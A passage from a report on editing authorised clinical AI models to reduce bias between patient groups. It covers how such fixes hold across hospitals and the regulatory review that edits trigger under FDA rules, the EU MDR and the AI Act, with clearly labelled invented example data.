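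After local fine-tuning or a change of base model, it is safer to derive the edit again, either by searching afresh for the units responsible for the bias or by fitting a new eraser to the new representations. This requires data from recent patients whose protected attributes are recorded. Because the head learned from representations without the new eraser, it may be less accurate if left unchanged, but refitting it may bring back part of the gap.

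Another option is to keep the edit active throughout retraining, so that the rest of the model adapts to it. Lo and colleagues suggest editing repeatedly during retraining for this reason. KINDER's best result on hospital records also came from training the network with the erasure step in place. But if the labels are biased, training will still push the model to use any remaining trace of the group.

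Testing a renewed LEACE eraser on the data used to fit it is close to worthless. He and colleagues point out that a fully trained linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on that data, so a maker that tests there will always appear to have succeeded. Sharma used a more informative control when measuring how much erasure reduces accuracy. He shuffled the patients' ages and sexes, built a new eraser from the shuffled records, and repeated this 100 times. If the real eraser changes the model's performance no more than the shuffled ones do, there is little sign that removing the attribute itself caused the change.

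Neither check measures harm to patients. To assess that, the maker has to measure the performance gap again, with and without the edit, in patients whose data were not used in the update or the edit. If the gap is the same either way, the edit no longer reduces it, and the maker needs another remedy.

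## Does the remedy hold at another hospital, and do other remedies hold better?

A remedy that closes a performance gap at one hospital may not close it at another, even if nobody retrains the model. No one seems to have edited a trained clinical model to reduce bias, moved it unchanged to a second hospital and measured the gap there. The evidence comes from models whose developers reduced bias during training or adjusted the outputs afterwards, and those remedies did not transfer reliably. There is also no good evidence that any alternative to editing holds better. In two benchmarks, no specialised training method reliably beat ordinary training or simple data balancing. All these experiments used research models, not authorised devices.

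### How a gap reopens without retraining

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it is used on. Suppose a maker has pruned the neuron that lowered group B's scores in the invented chest X-ray classifier, so that sensitivity is 90% in both groups. A second hospital buys the device and takes some of its X-rays with a portable machine. The classifier scores those images 0.2 lower for every patient, which reduces sensitivity on them to 70%.

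| Second hospital (invented data) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients X-rayed on the portable machine | 10% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 80% |
| Underdiagnosis rate | 12% | 20% |

The hospital has an underdiagnosis gap of 8 points, even though the model and threshold have not changed and the model no longer uses group membership. Erasing group membership would not help, because the machine causes the gap.

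Other differences between hospitals can have similar effects. If ill patients in group B arrive earlier in their illness, their X-rays show fainter signs and get lower scores. If the second hospital chooses its own threshold, a gap that was closed at 0.5 may reappear at 0.7. A change in disease rates alone doesn't change sensitivity, but it does change how likely a result is to be correct. With 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, about 3% of patients labeled healthy are ill if the disease affects 20% of patients, and about 8% if it affects 40%. A "healthy" result would then be less reliable for whichever group had more disease.

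Labels can also differ between hospitals. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) had a radiologist check 1,200 reports that software had labelled "no finding". The label was correct only 64.1% of the time, and least often for patients over 80. A hospital that labelled its images differently could measure a different age gap in the same model.

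In a real example, Gao and colleagues trained several kinds of model on CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, and set a separate threshold for each of eight groups defined by sex, age and race. They then tested the models on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, and do not mention refitting the thresholds. The table shows the largest difference in error rates between groups, in percentage points. Learning Not to Learn trains a model to hide demographic information, and FairAdaBN rescales activations differently for each group.

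| Method | Enlarged heart, Stanford | Enlarged heart, Boston | Fluid around lungs, Stanford | Fluid around lungs, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.6 | 47.1 | 7.9 | 30.4 |
| FairREAD | 11.3 | 37.8 | 7.7 | 16.6 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 15.2 | 35.9 | 8.8 | 25.4 |
| FairAdaBN | 14.0 | 53.6 | 8.1 | 26.8 |

Every gap at least doubled in Boston. FairREAD kept its advantage over ordinary training there, even though its gap for an enlarged heart more than tripled. For that condition, FairAdaBN had a smaller gap than ordinary training at Stanford but a larger one in Boston. These figures are rough because the largest difference among eight groups depends heavily on the smallest groups.

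### Fairness at home and elsewhere

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* is the largest study of whether fairness transfers. Its researchers trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering every combination of:

- four labels: no finding, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and a collapsed lung
- four attributes: age, race, sex, and sex and race together
- six training methods
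- 12 settings for each method, with three runs of each

One of the six methods was ordinary training. ReSample and GroupDRO give more weight to small or badly served groups. DANN and CDANN are adversarial methods, which train a second network to predict the attribute from the representation and train the main model to prevent this. The last method averages the model's parameters over the course of training. The researchers also trained models on skin and eye images.

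Ordinary training produced large gaps on data from the same source as the training data. The age gap in missed disease reached 30 percentage points on X-rays and 43 on eye images, while gaps on skin images were under 2. For an enlarged heart, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was 20 points. GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. However, among models that predicted "no finding", those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups.

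The researchers then tested the X-ray models on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUROC in Boston usually had a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of label and attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere were only weakly correlated. The other eight showed stronger positive correlations, including one of 0.98 for age and fluid around the lungs.

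The study breaks down a gap at a new hospital as follows:

new gap = old gap + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate)

In one example, a model trained on CheXpert underdiagnosed women and men at almost the same rate (a gap of −0.1 points). In Boston the gap was 3.2 points, because underdiagnosis rose by about 4 points for women and 1 point for men. The researchers chose thresholds separately for each dataset, so the comparison does not test a completely unchanged device.

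The study's other results are more encouraging for attempts to remove demographic information. The researchers compared ways of choosing a model using only the original hospital's data, then measured how much larger the chosen model's fairness gap was at other hospitals than that of the fairest model available. Across 42 combinations of dataset, label and attribute, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information gave better results on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. DANN, which removes demographic information during training, transferred best of the six methods. The paper's tiny P-values make both results look more certain than they are, because the tests compare repeated resamples of the same 42 combinations.

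### What this means for erasure

These results make erasure more plausible as a way to improve fairness at new hospitals, but the study did not test erasing information from a model after training. If the link between age and disease varies between hospitals, a model that relies on it less should be less affected when it changes. However, DANN shapes the whole network during training, whereas an eraser such as LEACE removes only linear information from a finished model. Models with less demographic encoding may also rely less on other local cues, such as scanner marks, which erasing age from one model would leave in place.

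An eraser can also depend on the disease rates where the maker fitted it. In the earlier example of a disease more common in women, linear erasure lowered every woman's score by 0.06 and raised every man's by 0.06. Suppose the disease rate at a second hospital is 20% in both sexes. Without the eraser, the average score would be 0.32 for both women and men. With it, the average would be 0.26 for women and 0.38 for men, so the edit would create a difference between the sexes. Task-conditional erasure would avoid this problem, because the original scores do not differ between women and men with the same diagnosis.

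Askari and Golnari tested erasure only on CheXpert, but they also measured gaps in unedited models on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They describe the fairness results for the two collections as different, partly because they used a different age group for comparison in each. In the NIH collection, the models missed disease more often in patients aged 40 to 60 than in those aged 60 to 80, by 6 to 10 points, much as they did in CheXpert. Erasing age might therefore help in both collections, but testing this would require fitting the eraser on one and evaluating it on the other.

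### Why fairness fails to transfer

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, developed a way to identify what has changed between two settings. They distinguish changes in who the patients are, in the diagnoses that similar patients receive, and in the images or records of similar patients with the same diagnosis. To test for any one of these changes, they reweight the patients so that the two settings match on the factors that influence it, then check whether a difference remains.

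A gap in sensitivity or specificity is sure to carry over to another setting if inputs from patients with the same diagnosis and protected attribute have the same distribution in both settings. The portable X-ray machine breaks this condition because it changes the mix of images from ill patients in group B.

The researchers first studied a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs and patient information. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a US remote dermatology service and tested it on 1,843 from Colombia. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three suggestions. The largest accuracy gap between age groups rose from 1.05 percentage points in the US data to 12.86 in Colombia. The researchers found every kind of difference they tested for between the two datasets. The Colombian patients were older, three of the 27 diagnostic categories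 differed in frequency even among patients of similar age and sex, and the images differed.

Their other model predicted whether an intensive care patient would stay more than three days. They trained it on patients from general intensive care units and tested it on patients from cardiac units in the same Boston hospital. They then used data from the general units to adjust its predictions so that error rates there were equal across age groups. The table shows the largest accuracy gap between age groups, in percentage points.

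| Units | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| General | About 7 | 0.8 |
| Cardiac | About 7 | 11.4 |

The adjustment nearly closed the gap in the general units but widened it in the cardiac units. A likely reason is that different patients were worse served in each, even though the gaps were similar in size. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worse served in the general units but among the better served in the cardiac units, so a correction based on one pattern could make the other worse. A fixed edit could fail in the same way, just as pruning chosen for one task lost much of its effect in another.

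Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used. Their tests can then show which remedies might work, although a test with few patients can miss an important change. Many existing remedies are designed for only one kind of change, but both case studies involved several at once.

### Evidence from newer studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 leave the same gap in the evidence. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies. In the 27 that tested a model at a centre that had not supplied training data, accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Only 11 studies checked fairness across groups of mothers, and five of them found significant accuracy gaps of more than 5 percentage points. None set a fairness limit in advance or tested a remedy on new patients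 as they arrived for care.

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reports that specificity fell by up to 24% at outside hospitals, although sensitivity stayed above 85% in most tests. Such a loss creates a gap between patient groups if it affects one more than another. Differences between scanners are one possible cause of lower performance at another hospital. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that a brain scan model performed similarly across most patient groups, but its performance differed between makes of scanner on two types of scan. Siemens made most of the scanners used to collect its training data.

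*FairGen* (2026) tests a remedy more directly, using synthetic medical images to balance the training data across demographic groups. In tests on three outside collections, accuracy remained competitive, but some measures of fairness improved at the expense of others. The review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* explains that success on a developer's own test data shows a remedy can work under those conditions but does not show that it will work elsewhere.

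### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by serving the better-served group worse, without helping the other group. In the unedited version of the invented classifier, a maker could close the underdiagnosis gap by changing the threshold for either group.

| Change (invented data) | Ill patients found, A | Ill patients found, B | Healthy patients flagged, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
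| None | 180 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 240 |
| Raise A's threshold to 0.7 | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 160 |
| Lower B's threshold to 0.3 | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 320 |

Both changes reduce the gap to zero. Raising group A's threshold does so by missing 40 more ill patients, and nobody in group B benefits. It does reduce false alarms.

Levelling down can be worse when a training method damages the model's ability to rank patients. Zhang and colleagues tested three methods that penalise a chest X-ray model for treating groups unequally. A strong enough penalty equalised error rates across groups, but it lowered AUROC and worsened calibration in every group. No penalty improved any group's overall performance, since each gain in sensitivity came with a loss of specificity.

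Another standard, max-min fairness, judges a model by how well it serves the worst-served group. Raising group A's threshold does not improve the result by this standard, because sensitivity in the worst-served group stays at 70%. In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) argue that max-min fairness suits diagnosis, where finding one patient's disease takes nothing from another. They consider equality between groups more important when patients compete for something scarce, such as intensive care beds. A device that orders a radiologist's queue of scans falls partly into the second category, because moving one patient up moves another down. Its maker should therefore report both the gap between groups and the results for the worst-served group.

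The FairPrune results show that pruning clearly risks levelling down. Erasure may too, but the evidence so far is inconclusive.

### How the remedies compare

No study has compared all these remedies at a second hospital. The table combines the evidence with inferences from how each one works.

| Remedy | What adapting it to a new hospital requires | Risk of levelling down |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced training data | Retraining, ideally with local patients | Lower |
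| Training to equalise errors | Retraining with patients' groups recorded | High |
| Separate thresholds | Local test data and each new patient's group | Depends which threshold moves |
| Pruning | New subgroup tests and perhaps a new search for units | High |
| Erasure | New subgroup tests and perhaps a new eraser | Uncertain |
| Narrower indication for use | Evidence that the hospital's patients and equipment fit it | Excluded patients lose the device |

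The two main benchmarks show how hard it is to beat simple training methods, but they do not include pruning, erasure or steering, so they don't show how editing would rank. Zong and colleagues trained over 7,000 models on ten collections of medical images to compare ordinary training with ten alternatives, including balanced data, GroupDRO and adversarial methods. No alternative was significantly better than ordinary training, either on data similar to the training data or on data from elsewhere. Some ranked above it on similar data but below it on data from elsewhere.

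SWAD, which averages a model's weights during training and uses no demographic information, performed most consistently. Zong and colleagues suggest that it did well because it does not assume a particular cause of bias, and real datasets usually have several. But the tests on outside data used only two pairs of datasets and mainly compared AUROCs, so they could have missed modest benefits, or gaps between groups at the threshold used for decisions.

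Choosing carefully among trained models improved results more reliably. When Zong and colleagues chose the ordinarily trained model with the best AUROC in the worst-served group, rather than the best overall AUROC, that group did significantly better and overall AUROC did not fall significantly. A maker that has trained several versions of a model can do this without editing any of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine alternatives to ordinary training on chest X-rays. None did better for the worst-served group than balanced training, which repeats images from smaller groups so that the model trains on equal numbers from each group. Balancing is therefore a sensible first step for a maker that can retrain. But adding data from more hospitals may not be enough. *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found sensitivity gaps in models trained on three X-ray collections,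 both separately and combined. A newer benchmark, *FairMedFM* (2024), applies six bias-reduction methods to foundation models, using 17 datasets in all.

Changing thresholds can greatly reduce gaps in error rates without retraining. Gao and colleagues kept their trained FairREAD models fixed and compared a single threshold of 0.5 with separate thresholds that balanced sensitivity and specificity in each group. Averaged over four conditions, the largest gap in error rates fell from 37.7 points to 12.9. Overall accuracy fell from 87% to 74%, but the original figure was misleadingly high because the models had labelled almost every image negative and most patients did not have the condition. Refitting thresholds at a new hospital is also easier than retraining a model. However, the intensive care results show that an output adjustment can fail badly if nobody refits it.

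A narrower indication for use limits the patients or settings for which a maker sells the device. Schrouff and colleagues similarly suggest choosing tasks where unfair errors would do less harm, such as outlining an organ instead of diagnosing disease. Narrowing the indication can keep the device out of places where nobody has shown that it works, though it does not make the model fairer. It is most useful when it excludes whatever causes the gap. For the invented classifier at the second hospital, excluding portable X-rays would restore 90% sensitivity in both groups among the remaining patients. But it would also deny the device to half of the ill patients in group B and only a tenth of those in group A, so correcting the scores on portable images would be better if the maker can do it.

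## Does editing an authorised model create a changed device that needs new review?

Editing an authorised model to close a performance gap almost always creates a changed device. In the United States, the maker will usually need FDA clearance before releasing it. In the European Union, the maker will usually have to involve its notified body, though the procedure depends on the device's class. Both systems let makers plan some changes in advance, but these plans will rarely cover an unexpected gap discovered after release. These conclusions come from the legal texts because there seems to be no public example of a maker using pruning, erasure or steering to correct bias in an authorised device.

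Suppose the hypothetical chest X-ray classifier is already on sale in both markets when its maker discovers the 20-point underdiagnosis gap. The maker closes the gap with a linear eraser that removes group membership from the representation passed to the head. Group B then has fewer missed diagnoses but more false alarms, and group A's results stay the same.

### The US test for a new 510(k)

Under the FDA regulation 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a maker needs a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in the device's intended use. The effect can be good or bad. FDA's guidance on applying this test, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), states that a maker will probably need a new 510(k) if it changes a device to mitigate a known risk or significantly improve clinical outcomes, whatever the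 answers to the agency's other questions.

The eraser's purpose is to reduce missed disease in group B, so it fits that description. A 20-point rise in group B's sensitivity makes it hard for the maker to argue that the effect is too small to be significant. That argument would also undermine any claim to have corrected a serious bias.

If a change has a less obvious purpose, FDA recommends working through these questions:

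1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity?
2. Does it only return the device to its cleared specification?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm, or a measure that controls such a risk?
4. Could it significantly affect clinical performance?

The maker's best chance of avoiding a new submission is under the second question. If the cleared specification required 90% sensitivity in both groups and a coding error caused the gap, correcting the error would only restore the device. An eraser probably does more than restore the device, because it adds a new component. In one of the agency's examples, a maker fixes a data-mixing bug by adding a separate database, and the fix does not count as restoration because it changes the design specification. An eraser would then meet the third and fourth tests, because it controls the risk of missed disease and changes clinical performance.

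The maker would have to submit a new 510(k) if the change could have a significant effect, even if the edited model passed the maker's own tests. Making many small edits would not avoid this rule, because the maker must compare each new version with the one the FDA most recently cleared. The maker would also have to consider unintended effects on performance if it pruned a network only to make it faster, even though such a change would not be an attempt to reduce a known risk.

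The rule is stricter for devices with premarket approval: their makers generally need FDA approval of a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is not significant.

### Reporting the correction

The maker may also have to tell the FDA about the problem it is fixing. Under 21 CFR Part 806, a correction includes modifying or relabelling a device without moving it from where it is used, so installing the eraser on a hospital's copy of the software would count. The maker must report a correction within 10 working days of starting it if the purpose is to reduce a risk to health. That risk can include temporary or reversible harm, so missed disease would often qualify. If the maker decides it does not have to report, it must keep a record of its reasons.

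Reporting a correction does not replace a new 510(k). FDA notes that a correction may need one if it alters the device rather than restoring it to its original specification. Hospitals might therefore keep using the biased version while FDA reviews the edited one. The maker could warn them about the gap and recommend that a radiologist promptly check group B's apparently healthy scans, but that warning could also be a reportable correction.

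### What a predetermined change control plan can cover

Congress authorised predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in 2022. The FDA reviews a PCCP as part of a marketing submission, and the maker can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each. The maker of a device already on sale without a PCCP cannot use this route to add the first eraser, but could include a PCCP in the new 510(k) for the eraser to cover later refits.

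FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), sets out three parts of a plan: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. The more detailed recommendations below come from the 2024 edition. According to The FDA Group (2025), in *RA/QA News Roll*, the agency later removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The 2024 edition cited one such policy in its advice on which patient characteristics to consider, so some of its wording on bias may no longer apply.

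The following outline covers later refits of the invented classifier's eraser. The numerical limits are only examples.

| Part of the PCCP | Outline entry (invented device) |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Refit the eraser for group membership on new patients, at most once a year. Release the same version to every hospital. Leave the network's weights, head, threshold and intended use unchanged. |
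| Protocol: data | Collect X-rays from several hospitals, with each patient's group and a diagnosis from a panel of radiologists. Keep the test data away from the staff who fit the eraser. |
| Protocol: retraining | Recalculate the eraser with the same formula. Check that no other part of the software has changed. |
| Protocol: performance | Compare the new version with the original and current versions. Release it only if the underdiagnosis gap is below 5 points and neither sensitivity nor specificity has fallen by more than 2 points in either group. |
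| Protocol: updates | Inform hospitals, update the labelling and monitor errors by group. Return to the previous version if the gap exceeds the limit. |
| Impact assessment | Weigh extra diagnoses against extra false alarms. Consider harm to other groups and the combined effect of repeated refits. |

FDA does not mention erasers, but using one resembles changes that the agency says may be suitable for a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), such as improving performance with new data or adapting a device for a specific subpopulation. The agency also asks whether each planned change requires retraining, which suggests that a plan could include direct edits. It recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so a promise to "reduce bias when necessary" would probably be too vague.

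Several changes would fall outside the outline:

- Erasing another attribute, or replacing linear erasure with a nonlinear method.
- Moving to a new foundation model.
- Using a different reference standard. In the agency's hypothetical example of ventilator software, this requires a new submission even though the PCCP listed the modification itself.
- Adding a new claim about a subgroup. The FDA gives the example of shoulder ultrasound software that improves for some children. Its maker needs a new submission to advertise the improvement because the PCCP did not include it.
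- Releasing a refitted eraser that fails the performance limits. The maker must record the failure and keep the existing version.

Failing to follow a PCCP can make it illegal to sell the device, and changing the plan generally requires another submission. If a maker closes a gap under a PCCP, another company that uses the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version from before the fix, even though that version has the larger gap, until the FDA clears the updated version in a later submission.

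### Notified bodies and field safety actions

Under the MDR's clearest rule on changes, section 4.10 of Annex IX, the maker needs the notified body's approval for any change to an approved device that could affect its safety and performance or the conditions prescribed for its use. The notified body then decides whether the device needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. Unlike the 510(k) test, the rule does not require the possible effect to be significant.

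This rule applies when the notified body has certified the technical documentation of that specific device, which happens mainly in the highest-risk class. Most diagnostic software is in the middle classes, IIa and IIb, for which the notified body typically certifies the maker's quality management system and examines the documentation for a sample of devices. The maker must tell the notified body about plans for substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices it covers. Annex VII also requires notified bodies and makers to have contracts that cover changes to a device's approved design, intended use or claims. The procedure for the invented classifier would therefore depend partly on its maker's contract. Adding an eraser that raises sensitivity by 20 points in one group is clearly a design change that the notified body should know about.

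The edit might also be a field safety corrective action, a step the maker takes to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident involving a device already on the market. The maker must report the action to the national authorities, normally before carrying it out, and send users a safety notice. A missed diagnosis could count as a serious incident, because the term can include incidents that might indirectly cause death or a serious deterioration in health.

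It is less clear whether a gap present from the start counts as an "incident". The MDR's definition includes a malfunction or a deterioration in performance, but a classifier that has always missed more disease in group B has not deteriorated. The definition also includes inadequate information from the maker. If the instructions gave a single sensitivity figure for all patients, hospitals had misleading information about group B. A maker that had disclosed the gap would have a stronger argument for treating the edit as an ordinary improvement.

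### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, even if the maker updates only copies already in use. Article 3(23) defines the term as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or changes the intended purpose. For a medical device's AI system, the provider will normally be the device maker. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) does not list the definition among the main 2026 amendments.

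The unplanned eraser does not change the classifier's intended purpose, so the question is whether it affects compliance. A change of this kind to accuracy or risk controls should count as affecting compliance, although a maker might argue that an edit which reduces bias can only improve it. "Affects" does not naturally mean "worsens", and nobody can know that an edit is an improvement without assessing it. In the clinical test by Askari and Golnari, erasure narrowed the gap for younger patients but reversed it for the oldest.

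The definition in Article 3(23), however, excludes changes planned in the initial assessment. Article 43(4) adds a specific exemption for systems that continue to learn after release, provided that the maker decided on the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The more convincing reading is that planned changes are also allowed for a fixed classifier whose maker occasionally refits an eraser, because the definition applies to every AI system. A narrower reading would allow them only for systems that keep learning. Under either reading, the maker should include the planned refits in its technical documentation.

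A plan accepted under the AI Act might not satisfy the MDR, which has no explicit equivalent of a PCCP. The notified body might still have to approve a refit that could affect safety or performance. Orrick reports that the Commission can now limit some AI Act requirements where sector laws contain equivalent AI-specific ones, but that power does not create a PCCP under the MDR.

The timing of an edit also matters, because a device already on the market when the Act's duties begin on 2 August 2028 is exempt until its design changes significantly. The Act's recitals equate such a change with a substantial modification. Adding the eraser to an older device in September 2028 could therefore bring it under the Act, while adding it in July would not. This gives makers a reason to look for gaps before the deadline, but it could also discourage those who find gaps afterwards from correcting them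 effectively. The proposed MDR reform might remove this problem, because the duties would no longer apply directly to devices.

### Edits applied while the model runs

None of the legal tests depends on a model's weights, so an eraser or steering vector can change an authorised device even though every weight stays the same. FDA defines software as the electronic instructions that control a device's "actions or output", and an eraser or steering vector adds to those instructions. The agency treats patches and "tweaks" as design changes, whatever the maker calls them. The AI Act refers to changes to an AI system, which includes more than its model's weights. The MDR's test is how a change could affect the device.

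Even changing one number in a device can require new review. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of a surgical robot adjusts how far an instrument can move before a safety system stops it. The maker needs a new 510(k) because that setting controls a risk of significant harm. Increasing the strength of a steering vector could require one for the same reason.

If the authorised device already includes an eraser or steering, the maker has to distinguish normal operation from a design change. The table applies the legal definitions to five cases.

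| Event after authorisation | Does it change the device? |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule steers the model for some patients but not others | No, because the authorised design includes the rule |
| The maker increases the steering strength | Yes, unless the authorisation covers the new setting |
| The maker refits the eraser | Yes, but a PCCP could cover it |
| The eraser refits itself on each hospital's data | Yes, and the PCCP would have to cover automatic local changes |
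| The maker permanently disables the eraser | Yes, because this removes a risk control |

FairSteer, which adds a direction only when a probe detects signs of bias, is an example of the first case. Its effect varies between patients, but the probe and the steering rule stay the same. Retraining the probe would be a design change.

Steering is most likely to be used in generative devices, where precedents will take some time to emerge. The Congressional Research Service reported in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. In March, the FDA had given a patient-facing application from RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which offers faster review but is not permission to sell.

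### When another company updates the foundation model

The device maker is responsible for the finished device even if another company developed its foundation model. When that company releases a new version of the model, the maker has to decide whether adopting it could significantly affect the device. The old eraser may not fit the new version's representations, so the maker must assess the eraser and the new version together. FDA says makers should know which versions of off-the-shelf software their devices contain.

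If the model runs on its developer's servers, an update could change every copy of the device before the device maker has tested it. The maker needs a contract that requires the developer to keep the current version available, give notice of updates and allow time for testing. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is unlikely to solve the problem, because the maker cannot specify changes that the developer has not yet designed.

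The FDA's view of the developer's own duties is unsettled. The FDA Group describes a petition from Mosaic Clinical Technologies about models that process both images and text and that hospitals are expected to fine-tune on their own data. Mosaic asks whether such a model is a component or a finished device, and whether it needs FDA authorisation before sale. If it is a component, most of the duties fall on the company that makes the finished device; otherwise, the developer would have to follow the rules on device changes when it updates the model.

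In the EU, the MDR places the main duties on the company that sells the device under its own name. Article 25 of the AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers of components under free and open-source licences are exempt, unless the components are general-purpose AI models. The developer of a specialised open-source radiology model might therefore have few duties to a device maker. But if the maker has its own copy of the weights, the developer cannot change the device without the maker's knowledge.

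Hospitals can also take on a manufacturer's duties. Under Article 16 of the MDR, anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The AI Act has a similar rule for substantial modifications. If several hospitals each pruned an authorised classifier to suit local patients, as Marcinkevičs and colleagues envisaged, each could become a manufacturer unless the MDR's exemption for devices that hospitals make and use themselves applied. It would be safer for the original manufacturer to control the local edits. The FDA allows local changes in a PCCP if the manufacturer explains which local conditions justify them.

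### Should the law look to developers or deployers?

The legal scholar Julian Nyarko, who worked with Ma and colleagues on *Breaking Down Bias*, argues that the law should focus on the companies that deploy a model. According to Stanford Law School's *Bias in Large Language Models*, he reasons that because pruning transfers poorly between tasks, a developer cannot remove bias once for every use. The company using the model for a particular purpose is better placed to find and correct the bias that matters there. Regulators could require these companies to audit their systems for bias, disclose how they use AI and comply with discrimination law.

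Nyarko's example of a deployer is an online retailer that uses OpenAI's models to recommend products. The closest equivalent in medicine is the device maker, which chooses the medical purpose and builds the finished product. But in the AI Act, "deployer" means the organisation that uses the system, usually a hospital. Nyarko's argument gives little support for moving responsibility from the maker to the hospital, which may have neither access to the model's internals nor enough patients from a small group to measure a gap.

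Evidence from work other than pruning also supports Nyarko's position. Steed and colleagues found that reducing bias in a general model before fine-tuning had almost no effect on the finished classifier. But the edit by Karvonen and Marks carried over from artificial examples to realistic hiring tasks, so some corrections transfer. One non-clinical study of pruning also doesn't show that developers can do nothing useful.

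Nyarko accepts that there are good reasons to hold developers accountable for some harms. The case for giving them duties is strongest where only they have the necessary information or control. A developer knows what data it trained the model on and when it plans to change the model. It can also decide whether device makers can access the representations they need for erasure or steering. If many devices use the same foundation model, a fault in the model could affect all of them, and having every maker investigate the cause separately would be wasteful.

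These arguments support different duties for each party. The device maker should be responsible for performance gaps in the finished product, because it chooses the purpose, the threshold and the edit. The developer should disclose known weaknesses and give notice of updates. The hospital should use the authorised version as instructed, report problems, and tell the maker if its patients or equipment differ from those in the instructions. If a developer refuses to provide the information or access a maker needs to control a known risk, the maker should choose another model.

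## What evidence should FDA and notified bodies ask for?

FDA and notified bodies should ask for evidence that an edited device makes fewer harmful errors in new patients, with results for each patient group it serves. Neither FDA nor the notified bodies seem to have published a plan for testing an edit to a model's internals. The plan below draws on regulators' existing recommendations and requirements, researchers' proposals, and inferences from the experiments on research models.

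Two of the proposals come from papers on other subjects. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) proposes that a pricing model pass only if the data show its gap is within a set limit. *Suitability Filter* (2025) offers a way to check whether a model in use has become much less accurate than it was in testing.

| Evidence | Status |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity in each group, with 95% intervals | FDA recommends it |
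| Test patients who played no part in fitting or choosing the edit | FDA recommends separate test data; applying this to the edit is inferred |
| Edited and unedited versions tested on the same patients at fixed thresholds | Inferred |
| Results for groups the edit did not target | FDA recommends it for the main groups; inferred for combinations |
| A limit on the gap, set in advance | The AI Act will require preset metrics and thresholds; the equivalence test is proposed in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* |
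| Comparison with random edits of equal size | Inferred |
| Comparison with a simpler remedy | Inferred from the MDR's duty to reduce risk as far as possible |
| Tests at outside sites | FDA recommends it |
| Repeat tests after each planned update | FDA recommends it within a PCCP; otherwise inferred |
| Monitoring by group, with a trigger for action | FDA recommends monitoring; *Suitability Filter* proposes a related test; group results and the trigger are inferred |

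### Testing the edit on new patients

The most important results are sensitivity and specificity in each group, with the edit and without it. The maker should fix the threshold before the test. If it moves the threshold and edits the model at the same time, nobody can tell which change closed the gap between groups.

The maker must test the edited model on patients whose data it used neither to train the model nor to choose the edit. If a maker tries 20 pruning strengths and picks the one with the smallest gap, that gap will be small partly by luck, and it will probably be larger in other patients.

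FDA recommends testing a diagnostic device and its comparator on the same patients, so that neither gets easier cases. For an edited device, the natural comparator is the unedited version. Suppose both versions read scans from the same 400 ill patients in group A. The edited version detects six patients the unedited version missed, but misses ten that the unedited version detected. Sensitivity has fallen by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 1. If the maker had tested each version on a separate sample of 400, with sensitivity around 85%, the interval would extend about 5 points on either side of the estimate. Clinicians could also examine the 16 scans on which the two versions disagree.

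The maker should report, for each group, how many ill patients the device found and how many healthy patients it flagged, because the gap between groups can narrow when the device gets worse for the group it had served better. The report should include groups the edit did not target. Askari and Golnari's eraser, for example, reversed the gap for the oldest patients.

Specificity matters because false alarms also harm patients. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response to an FDA discussion paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the agency to consider both patients wrongly sent to care they don't need and patients who need care but aren't sent to it. The Chamber, whose members include device makers, also wants FDA to test devices on the specific tasks they will perform instead of judging their general competence. That would suit edited language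 models, since an edit that works on one task may do little on another.

### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

A maker can't conclude that the groups now fare equally well just because a test of the edited device found no statistically significant gap between them, for the reason shown in the table.

| Invented result | Small study | Large study |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients in each group | 40 | 4,000 |
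| Found in group A | 36 (90%) | 3,600 (90%) |
| Found in group B | 31 (77.5%) | 3,520 (88%) |
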